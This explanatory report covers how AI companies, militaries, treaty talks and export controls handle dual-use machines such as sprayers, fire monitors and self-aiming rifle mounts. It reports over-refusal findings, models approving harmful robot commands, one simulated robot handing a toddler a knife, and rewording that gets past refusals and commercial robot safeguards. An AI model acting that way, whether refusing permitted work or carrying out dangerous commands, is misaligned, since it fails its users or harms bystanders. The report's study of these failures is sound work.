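A banned user can log in and submit an appeal form, which Anthropic's safeguards team reviews. An appeal is less useful to someone who doesn't know what they did. In an unverified complaint on the forum thread *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a user whose organisation had lost access wondered whether conversations about fertilizer, GPS satellites or other farming topics had caused the ban. The guess may well be wrong, but a weed-sprayer company could easily end up in the same position, because its engineers regularly talk about chemicals, aiming and drones.

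Anthropic lets customers doing some kinds of dual-use work apply for safeguards adjusted to that work. Its policy names two of these verified-access schemes, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. They are meant to replace a stated purpose, which anyone can type, with facts about the applicant that are harder to fake. Anthropic names no equivalent for machinery. One would be useful for fire brigades and sprayer manufacturers, but it would verify customers, not what they attach to the machine, which for a licensed spraying contractor could be a rifle instead of a sprayer.

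### Judging the answer instead of the asker

Training also affects what a model will do before anyone considers a ban. Developers used to train models mainly to refuse requests that looked malicious, which is a test of intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, showed that a change of wording could easily defeat this test. They gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details of a circuit that ignites a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. The model answered the one worded like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began "Tell me how to light".

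The OpenAI team's alternative, safe-completion training, is based on judging the answer. OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way, and the model withheld the figures even when given the innocuous-sounding request. It pointed the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a checklist for suppliers and a circuit template with symbols in place of numbers.

The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples that apply a written safety policy and choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational details, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the second, grading models score each response for safety, *s*, and helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

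*r = h × s*

With invented scores, for example, complete instructions for something dangerous might get a helpfulness score of *h* = 1 and a safety score of *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, so it might get *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 gets 0.6, so training pushes the model towards it. Because the scores are multiplied, a safety score of zero makes the reward zero however helpful the response is. Minor violations get intermediate safety scores, so they reduce the reward less than severe ones.

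OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to use a consequence test based on probable harm, which is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. The policy still includes an intent test. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse to provide even general information that it would give anyone else.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. GPT-5's reasoning version gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the team also trained a matched pair that differed only in the safety method. In that pair, safe-completion also improved safety on dual-use prompts but slightly reduced it on malicious requests for illicit help. The team thinks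 those extra failures were probably less severe.

The more important result may be that GPT-5's unsafe answers were less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7 per cent of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. The gains in helpfulness are harder to interpret because a bare refusal gets the lowest score on the four-point scale, so a refusal with some safety advice counts as an improvement. In the matched pair, average helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point. Human reviewers who compared answers to 2,000 prompts preferred the new approach overall. They rated 90 per cent of GPT-5's answers safe and 85 per cent of o3's, a smaller gap than the automated graders found on the dual-use and malicious prompts.

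For the motorised mount, this training would probably help more with design than with operation. A model can explain how gun mounts absorb recoil without giving dimensions, but it has no similar way to partly comply with a command to turn the mount 20 degrees. Even in design work, shared tracking code would remain ambiguous when the answer is judged. A grader would have to estimate who is likely to ask for the code and how easily they could get it elsewhere, so the judgement would still depend on a statistical guess about users' intentions.

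Research since then has moved further from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on explanations and safer alternatives, and proposes a way to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests a model refuses. But newer models are not always better at telling risky requests from safe ones. *RefusalBench* tested this in 18 models with biological research prompts, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for none. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, but ranked only seventh by how often it refused, so a model that refuses often may just be refusing the wrong requests. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than earlier versions and was no better at spotting dual-use requests.

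### Testing models that control robots

A model that controls a robot has to judge the scene as well as the words. Google DeepMind's main tests of this are the ASIMOV benchmarks. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., 2025) used the first of these to test models on safety questions with and without a "constitution", a set of written rules placed at the start of the prompt. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) defines the score as the share of cases in which the model's verdict, safe or unsafe, matches a human's. Automatically amending one machine-written constitution raised that share from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent.

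This score penalises over-refusal, because a model that calls everything dangerous gets every harmless case wrong. But a single accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors were harmless cases judged dangerous and how many were dangerous cases judged harmless. A fire brigade would want to know whether the model got 19 per cent of cases wrong by refusing to spray burning sheds or by being willing to spray bystanders.

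The second version was harder. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could estimate the risk and severity of injuries, recognise developing dangers in video, and respect a particular robot's limits. In one task, the model had to point to the objects a robot could pick up, given a stated lifting limit of 20 kilograms. According to the summary in *ARC* (2026), a paper on governing deployed robots, models understood danger better in text than in video, and none reasoned adequately about a specific robot's limits. Smaller, faster models generally scored lower than large ones, which is a problem for an aiming mount because it needs a fast model on the machine itself.

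In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests, among other things, whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions involving the model that drives the motors, and whether it asks for human help when uncertain. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reported significant gains for its new planning model in following safety instructions and in tests involving nearby people. *ARC* objects that a test of this kind can't settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says its models should stop work when someone enters the robot's operating area, but that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Researchers have already bypassed safeguards on commercial robots. In November 2026 Google released a benchmark for resistance to such attacks and reported 99.5 per cent resistance for its Gemini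 4 Argon model, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

Other tests have gone worse. A 2025 study described in King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* found that every model it covered approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. In September 2026, the robotics group Robocurve had three models control real two-armed robots and gave them five deliberately hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and that 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, that model refused that task every time, and the other 280 trials produced only two refusals. Some of the 278 trials without an explicit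 refusal may still have failed because the robot was clumsy. Because every task was hazardous, a robot that refused everything would have had a perfect score.

Models that are careful in conversation can be careless when controlling a robot, partly, it seems, because they misunderstand what is in front of them. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved well. In simulation, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so 30 per cent is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. The result does show that a model's good behaviour in text is weak evidence that it will behave well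 when controlling a robot.

A model can also react too slowly to prevent an accident. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in a simulated city that kept moving while they reasoned. The models completed most of their tasks, but in the hardest setting only 0.7 per cent of runs finished without a safety event. Similarly, a fire monitor could hit a firefighter who walked into the line of the jet while the model was still processing the previous image. Additional training reduced collisions substantially, but a controller with a fixed angle limit doesn't have to wait for the model.

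Most of these tests cover accidents and obviously dangerous orders, but someone building a weapon will try to avoid giving such orders. Better perception would still help with enforcement, because a model can't refuse to aim a rifle that it doesn't recognise in the camera image.

### Models that anyone can download

Account bans, classifiers and appeals all require the company to run the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone can copy the file and run the model offline. Turning "front left" into an angle is not demanding, and Gizmodo pointed out that many open models could do what ChatGPT did for the turret.

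The licence still applies to a downloaded copy, but it is hard to enforce. Suppose someone uses Meta's Llama to control a rifle mount, contrary to its terms. Meta receives no messages from the machine, so it must first learn that the mount exists. It must then show that the software inside is Llama, which is difficult if the owner has retrained and renamed it and won't hand over the computer. Finally, it needs a court with jurisdiction over the owner. Meta can declare the licence terminated at any point, but the file will keep working. The owner may also have trained away the model's tendency to refuse, so Meta can't rely on the safeguards built into the weights either.

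A licence has more effect on an established business. A tractor manufacturer has lawyers, insurers and customers who may ask which models it uses, and it would rather not defend a breach in public. Websites that host models can also remove an adapted version if its maker advertises it for weapons. So the terms mostly restrain people who identify themselves and care about their reputation, and someone building a turret in private may do neither.

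Companies could avoid the problem by keeping their best robot models on their own servers. Robocurve's team reports, on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, that the hosted model Claude Fable 5 sometimes outperformed leading open robot models at simple tasks with real robot arms. But open models can still do plenty, and there are good reasons to want one. For example, a weed sprayer often works in fields with poor mobile coverage, where it would keep stopping if its model ran on a distant server.

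## What changes when the customer is a military?

A usage policy that bans weapons work is reasonable for most customers, because most have no legitimate need for a weapon, but an army does. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's general terms, an army could use a model to plan meals, but the weapons ban would rule out both a gun that shoots down incoming missiles and one that picks out human targets in a street. Because the ban doesn't distinguish between these guns, AI companies that want military customers have turned to other criteria: whether a human decides to use force, whether the use is legal, and who the customer is.

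### The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has its own rule about human decisions, Directive 3000.09. The 25 January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Sari (2026), who compares definitions of such weapons, notes that the Directive defines an operator as a person, so a second computer can't fill the role.

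This definition depends on the decision stage of the control pipeline, not the actuator. If a soldier steers the rifle mount from a screen and fires it, the mount is not autonomous. If the soldier picks out one truck and the software then tracks it and fires, the Directive classes the weapon as semi-autonomous. If the soldier switches the mount on and lets the software choose targets, it is autonomous, although the rifle and motors are the same in all three cases. It remains autonomous even with a stop button, because the definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. The fire hose and the herbicide sprayer fall outside the Directive because they aren't weapons, even though the sprayer chooses its own targets.

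The Directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against incoming missiles are exempt from that review. The Directive sets no minimum for "appropriate", and the Department can amend it without asking Congress.

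### Anthropic's two restrictions

The Department of War began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". Both prohibitions were much narrower than its general weapons ban. A rifle mount that a soldier aims and fires would probably not have breached either.

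Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

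The government could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. Instead, on 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 6 March, the Department's chief information officer gave its offices at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

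Anthropic brought two cases because the Department had used two statutes. The California case challenged a designation under a defence procurement law. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) follows that case from the courtroom. The Washington case went straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court there, and challenged a designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that designation but agreed to hear the case quickly.

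On 27 August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic. She wrote that "the record is slim" for the government's justification. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports her central finding that the designation did not rest on a credible threat and that the government had imposed it in retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism during the contract negotiations.

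The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a national-security risk inside its systems. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority considered it the Secretary's responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology. The majority also accepted that a vendor's power to influence its own model can be a security risk. Because the two courts ruled on separate designations, Anthropic's victory in California did not put Claude back into the Pentagon's systems.

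On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take up the case. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive, which is a small sample.

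### Who should decide what is lawful?

The two courts ruled on what a government may do to a supplier that refuses a military use of its AI. Neither had to decide whether Claude should guide autonomous weapons, and the older question of who sets the limits remains open.

Metz (2026), in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, reports that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues the government's side more fully on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to the operational uncertainty when a "mission-critical AI vendor reserves control over lawful military uses".

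This argument has some merit. A rifle manufacturer loses control of the rifle on delivery, whereas a company that runs or updates a model may be able to change the model's behavior during a campaign. A commander would reasonably want to know in advance whether the software will refuse a task. Voters can also remove a government, at least in principle, but they can't remove Anthropic's board.

Amodei conceded part of this in a public statement on the day of the refusal, accepting that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. His main objection to autonomous weapons was that current models are not reliable enough for them. That is a manufacturer's claim about its product, and manufacturers usually know more about their products' faults than buyers do. The argument in the rehearing petition is instead about power. According to the petition, if the ruling stands, the Secretary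 may punish any contractor "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive".

At the D.C. Circuit's May hearing, Judge Katsas said of Claude, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. He offered this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude the model, but it also supports Anthropic's point that a model that might not do what the government wants is a poor choice for selecting human targets.

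"Any lawful use" also doesn't specify who checks that a use is lawful. The Department's own lawyers usually judge first, often in secret, and many military decisions never reach a court. The phrase sets a test of both intent and legality that the customer applies to itself. A company that accepts this wording relies on the customer's honesty and on whatever the law happens to prohibit.

### OpenAI's red lines

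OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department within days of Anthropic's refusal. In a letter to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) said that the agreement includes the company's three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no use of OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions.

The contract language that OpenAI published is weaker than that list. It allows the Department to use the models for all lawful purposes, but forbids using them to independently direct autonomous weapons *where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control*. Critics read the condition as a loophole, because the clause doesn't cover a weapon unless another rule already requires human control of it. Directive 3000.09, the most obviously relevant policy, calls for appropriate human judgment but doesn't require a human decision on each shot.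 Critics also worried that the Department could relax its policies later. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when the parties signed, which addresses the worry about later changes but not the first objection.

The surveillance clause drew a similar complaint. OpenAI added a sentence barring the Department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. An agency that collects Americans' messages while monitoring foreigners could say that it did not intend to surveil Americans.

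OpenAI replies to such readings that it doesn't depend on the wording alone. The letter describes technical guardrails that refuse, limit or redirect prohibited requests, and embedded staff who watch for problems. When it announced the deal, OpenAI also said that it would run the models only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. That last safeguard is close to a hardware test. A drone that loses its radio link can't consult a model on a distant server, so the model can't do the final aiming. The model could still choose targets, for example by ranking 200 vehicles in satellite images and sending the coordinates to drones that need only a small tracking program for the final aiming.

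The embedded staff could see much more than a company sees from an anonymous turret builder's messages, but if they find a breach, OpenAI promises only to "work with the Department to remediate". Guardrails that can refuse a request also give OpenAI some influence over what the military's software does. The D.C. Circuit's majority counted that kind of influence against Anthropic. The only apparent reason to consider it harmless in one vendor and a risk in the other is that the Department trusts one of them.

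### Judgment without a decision on every shot

In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI argues that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, not "a small group of private actors". OpenAI still keeps a list of uses it won't support, including mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight.

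By OpenAI's definition, appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". Humans must make informed decisions about the conditions of use, including the type of target, the area and the duration. Suppose an officer sets the rifle mount to fire on any armoured vehicle that enters a marked valley during the next two hours, then walks away. Nobody chooses the individual vehicles, so the weapon is autonomous under Directive 3000.09. It might still be acceptable under OpenAI's principles, after what the company calls heightened scrutiny. The letter to Amnesty rules out directing autonomous weapons systems and does not mention that a use like this might be acceptable.

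OpenAI declines to separate offensive from defensive operations, arguing that the same operation may count as either depending on its purpose and context. It is probably right, since an air-defence gun can protect a city or an invading column. But without that distinction, the customer's identity matters more. OpenAI favours the United States and its allies, but says that alliance alone is not enough and that some important partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". It expects to work out the details case by case, as common-law judges do. Unlike those judges, who publish their reasons, it commits only to sharing its precedents inside the company, subject to legal and security obligations.

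Both companies' usage policies have exception clauses that allow arrangements of this kind. Anthropic tailors contracts to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities". A military would need such a contract for more than weapons, because Anthropic's general policy also prohibits "battlefield management" as a form of tracking. These customers negotiate their terms starting from the published policy, and outsiders usually can't read the resulting contracts.

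### A United Nations definition based on capability

A promise of lawful use restricts an army only as much as the law does, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular kinds of arms. On 4 September 2026, the convention's group of government experts agreed on a characterisation of a lethal autonomous weapon system. Aurel Sari's EJIL: Talk! post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the text. The system is a combination of one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". It must be "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target, causing loss of life, without its human operator stepping in.

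This is a hardware test in the broad sense, although software supplies most of the capability. The group's chair came close to saying this before the group adopted the text. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said that the characterisation does not depend on the purpose of the design or on the system's primary function, and that the group had considered proposals to make it do so but had not adopted them. Because "capable of" also covers the phrase about loss of life, which looks like a consequence test, a machine can meet the definition before it has killed anyone.

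At least on the chair's reading, the rifle mount meets the definition if its software can choose a target and shoot, so an army could not escape the definition by calling automatic fire a backup mode. It is unclear from the text whether a mount that lacks the feature but could get it in an update also qualifies. This matters because an update might take minutes.

The chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". It applies when soldiers identify a particular formation and send the weapon after it, because they have chosen the targets. The weapon still counts as autonomous if they name a class, such as trucks, and the system decides which trucks to hit. The exception would not cover the officer with the marked valley.

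The new wording, "operating together", may cover far more than the gun. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, used "functionally integrated combination", which suggested parts that a weapon needs in order to work. The chair considers the two phrases equivalent. Sari doubts it, because in a military network one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third machine may fire, with the roles changing by the hour. Under the looser wording, a drone with a thermal camera, like the one that guides the Dortmund fire monitor, could become part of a weapon system once an army connects it to a gun. It might then need the legal review that many states must carry out for new weapons.

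The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported the characterisation but wanted firmer prohibitions. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger or whose target profile represents people. The ban would depend on detection, where the three machines first differ. It would allow a turret that recognises only drones but prohibit the same turret with a network trained on people. An inspector would have to examine the software to tell the two turrets apart, and an owner could swap one network for the other after the inspection.

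The ICRC also wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Its counterexample is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day and then returns to its ordinary route. A weapon that learned to target the bus while it carried soldiers could later kill commuters. Dual-use machines pose the same problem for regulators, but here the target's use changes while its hardware stays the same.

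### The November review conference

The experts' text has no legal force of its own, and some states took care to keep it that way. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" in the text only restates existing obligations, and that references to human control don't require constant control of a weapon. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the report understated the progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

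The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide whether to start those negotiations. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week, but the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft changed overnight. At about two in the morning on 21 November, under the draft, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

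The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". Løvold thinks states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention, where Russia and the United States could not veto the rules but would not have to join.

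Until a treaty covers such weapons, an army that agrees with an AI company on "any lawful use" of a self-aiming rifle is bound by the general laws of war. For example, it may not deliberately attack civilians or use a weapon that can't distinguish them from soldiers. These laws govern the conduct and effects of an attack, but they don't require a person to choose each target.

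## How do export controls tell a farm drone from a weapon?

Export controls apply when a machine crosses a border, earlier than the laws of war, which apply to an army that already has its weapons. They cover many machines that nobody sold as weapons, but they seldom forbid a sale outright. Usually the exporter must get a licence, which lets an official consider the particular drone and buyer. An overinclusive rule therefore often means that a farmer waits some weeks and does some paperwork but still gets the drone.

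Most countries start with a hardware test, a control list that describes products by features such as size, range and endurance. End-use controls add an intent test, which can restrict any item, listed or not, because of what the recipient will do with it. Governments also keep lists of buyers they distrust.

### Two entries on the American list

The US State Department keeps a Munitions List for weapons and most military equipment. The Commerce Department's Commerce Control List covers dual-use goods and some less sensitive military ones. An exporter uses the Commerce list in roughly four steps:

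1. Find the entry that describes the product.
2. Read the entry's reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology.
3. Look up each reason in a chart of countries. A mark beside the destination means that the sale needs a licence.
4. Check whether an exception removes that requirement, and whether an end-use or end-user control adds one.

Two entries matter most for farm drones, and the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, gives the current text of both. Entry 9A012 covers non-military drones designed to fly beyond the operator's natural vision if they can stay up for an hour or more. It also covers those that can stay up for 30 to 60 minutes if they are designed to take off and fly stably in gusts of 25 knots (about 46 km/h). The exporter must calculate endurance for still air at sea level. These features are as useful for surveying land as for military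 scouting.

Entry 9A120 covers other drones that can fly themselves, or that an operator can fly out of sight, if they have a spraying system that holds more than 20 litres. Its notes list crop-dusting pesticides as an example of what the system might spray, so the coverage of farm drones is deliberate. A firefighting drone carrying 30 litres of water probably qualifies too, because the notes' definition of an aerosol includes any liquid payload, other than fuel, that is dispersed in the air.

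A large spraying drone stays under missile-technology controls even if its maker fits a bigger battery. An hour's endurance moves it from 9A120 to 9A012, which applies the same controls to any drone that meets the spraying criteria. Both entries cover only aircraft, so a weed-spraying ground robot could carry 1,000 litres without meeting either.

### Why 20 litres?

The limit comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the United States Studies Centre's *US MTCR reform and its implications for Australian industry and defence* (2025) describes as a voluntary arrangement to curb the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Seven governments announced it in 1987. Gormley and Speier's *Controlling Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2003) explains that its strictest controls applied to systems that could carry 500 kg for 300 km. The regime's founders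 took 500 kg as the minimum weight of a fairly crude nuclear weapon, and 300 km as the relevant distance in the smallest regions where someone might use one.

Neither figure works well for chemical or biological weapons, which can weigh much less. In 1993 the regime added drones with a range of 300 km, whatever their payload. That still left out a crop-duster that flies only a few kilometres. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 this gap looked dangerous, partly because the hijackers had taken an interest in crop-dusting aircraft.

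Gormley and Speier also describe Iraqi experiments with spray tanks, including a project that converted a Czech training jet and gave it a tank that reportedly held 300 litres. A slow, steady aircraft could release nearly all of a liquid biological agent, whereas a ballistic missile's explosive impact might destroy nine-tenths of it. The fear that Iraq could spray such agents from drones was reasonable, though the evidence for it turned out to be weak. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the country's weapons, concluded that Iraq's remaining drones were for reconnaissance and electronic warfare.

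MTCR members approved the 20-litre item in Buenos Aires in September 2003, and the United States added entry 9A120 in May 2004, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2004). Other members added similar controls. The *UAV Policy Statement* (2023) from CropLife Australia, a trade body for farm chemicals, warns importers that Australia's list has the same limit.

Neither the 2004 rule nor Gormley and Speier's account of the draft explains why the limit is 20 litres rather than 10 or 50. By Gormley and Speier's reasoning, even a small sprayer could be dangerous. They warn that terrorists could use light drones to deliver kilograms of a biological agent, and 16 litres of water weighs 16 kg. The limit may have been a compromise that spared the smallest machines. It has at least one practical advantage, which is that a customs officer can measure a tank without having to predict what someone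 will later put in it.

The 2004 version exempted a drone if the exporter shipped it without its spraying system, so a seller could in principle have avoided the control by shipping the aircraft and the tank separately. (A separate entry, 2B352, covers some sprayers made for aircraft, but not every tank and pump.) The current text closes this loophole by including drones "designed or modified to incorporate" a system above the limit, even if they ship without it. As a result, an inspector may have to work out what a drone shipped without a sprayer was designed to carry.

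The exemption for model aircraft changed in a similar way. In 2004 it covered models "intended for" recreation or competition, and it now covers those "specially designed" for these purposes. At least as written, the exemption now depends on the designer's purpose rather than the owner's plans.

### What the United States eased in January 2026

On 20 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, relaxed the rules for civilian drones. Its notice in the Federal Register makes two main changes.

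Drones in the 30-to-60-minute class of 9A012 no longer need a licence on national-security grounds for export to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Previously the exemption covered only Australia, Canada and Britain.

BIS also opened an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization to drones with a range of at least 300 km and to sprayers above 20 litres. Exporters had usually needed an individual licence to send these to any country except the same three. The exception covers exports to a narrower group of partners and allies, including Germany and Japan, and exporters must meet notification and reporting requirements. It excludes any drone that can deliver at least 500 kg over at least 300 km.

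BIS wrote that the controls had "not kept pace" with the commercial market, where consumers can now cheaply buy capabilities that once gave armies an advantage. It was also carrying out an order from President Trump to help American drone makers sell abroad. It pointed out that foreign manufacturers already offer plenty of the smaller drones.

BIS estimated that the change would save 30 licence applications a year. That is a small number, though it would have seemed large in 2003, when US officials told Gormley and Speier that they couldn't remember a single application to export a civilian drone. The estimate leaves out companies that never applied because they expected trouble. Still, the change probably has only a modest effect on who can get a large sprayer, because Chinese companies make many of the world's farm drones and China isn't a member of the MTCR.

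BIS kept the 20-litre limit but added to the list of countries it trusts with drones over that limit. This suggests that it found it easier to assess buyers than to assess drones by their tanks.

MTCR members have argued for years about how to measure even the 500 kg limit. A designer can often trade payload for fuel, so a drone advertised as carrying 400 kg for 600 km might manage 500 kg for 300 km. The regime takes such trades into account. Altitude also affects range, because some aircraft burn less fuel higher up. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, recounts a dispute between the United States and France over a cruise missile that France planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates. Under the regime's rules, the exporting government alone decides what the range is.

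### A 16-litre and a 40-litre sprayer

Suppose an American company makes two farm drones, both with autopilots. The small one has a 16-litre tank and can fly for 20 minutes. The large one has a 40-litre tank and can fly for 25. Neither flies long enough to fall under 9A012, so whether each is controlled depends on the size of its tank.

| Destination | 16-litre sprayer | 40-litre sprayer before January 2026 | 40-litre sprayer now |
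|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Germany | No licence | Individual licence | Exception, with notification and reporting |
| Brazil | No licence | Individual licence | Individual licence |

These results apply if the buyer and the purpose raise no concern. The 500 kg limit is irrelevant because 40 litres of herbicide weighs about 40 kg and the drone could hardly carry it 300 km.

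Small design changes alter the answers. If the company gives the small sprayer a frame that also accepts a 25-litre tank, 9A120 covers it as well as the large one, even if every customer orders the smaller tank. If a better battery lets the small sprayer fly for 40 minutes and handle 25-knot gusts, 9A012 applies. A sale to Germany would then have needed a licence until January but would not need one now, while a sale to Brazil would still need one.

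The limit also applies to each drone separately. Ten small sprayers carry 160 litres in total, four times as much as the large one, but the list requires no licence for any of them. An order for ten might still attract attention for reasons other than their combined capacity.

### Parts, mounts and the "specially designed" test

A rifle mount on a tripod is easier to classify than a flying sprayer. The *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) includes gun-mountings, defined as fixtures designed to mount a gun on a ground vehicle, aircraft, vessel or structure. The US Munitions List covers accessories specially designed for automatic targeting. So the rifle mount needs a licence almost everywhere, while the same mount with a fire hose or a ground-based herbicide sprayer generally does not. Putting the rifle on a robot doesn't change this. The State Department noted in the Federal Register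 that exporters must judge ground robots by the ordinary criteria for vehicles, regardless of how they move or who or what steers them.

The motors and brackets are harder. Many American entries cover parts only if they are "specially designed" for a listed product. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a part provisionally meets this test if its development gave it the properties responsible for the controlled performance, or if it is for use in or with a listed product. Almost any screw in a controlled drone would satisfy the second condition, so the regulations then release several kinds of part:

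- simple hardware such as screws, washers, springs and wire;
- parts that the government has formally classified as less sensitive;
- parts equivalent in function, performance, form and fit to one already in production for an uncontrolled product;
- parts developed for use in both controlled and uncontrolled products;
- general-purpose parts, developed with no particular product in mind.

A part's export status depends on its history as well as its abilities. A motor sold for years to makers of camera stands is still an ordinary motor when a gun-mount manufacturer buys it. But if the company that makes it redesigns the shaft to fit only the gun's cradle, the new motor is no longer equivalent to the old one and probably loses its exclusion, even though it has the same speed and strength.

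A part's development history is easier to check than its designers' intentions, but a company can still shape that history. An engineer who expects a part to end up in a turret might also list a weed sprayer in the design file as an intended use. To discourage this, the regulations require documents from the time of development to support the exclusions for mixed and general-purpose parts. The company can't add the sprayer afterwards, but an engineer can still include it from the start.

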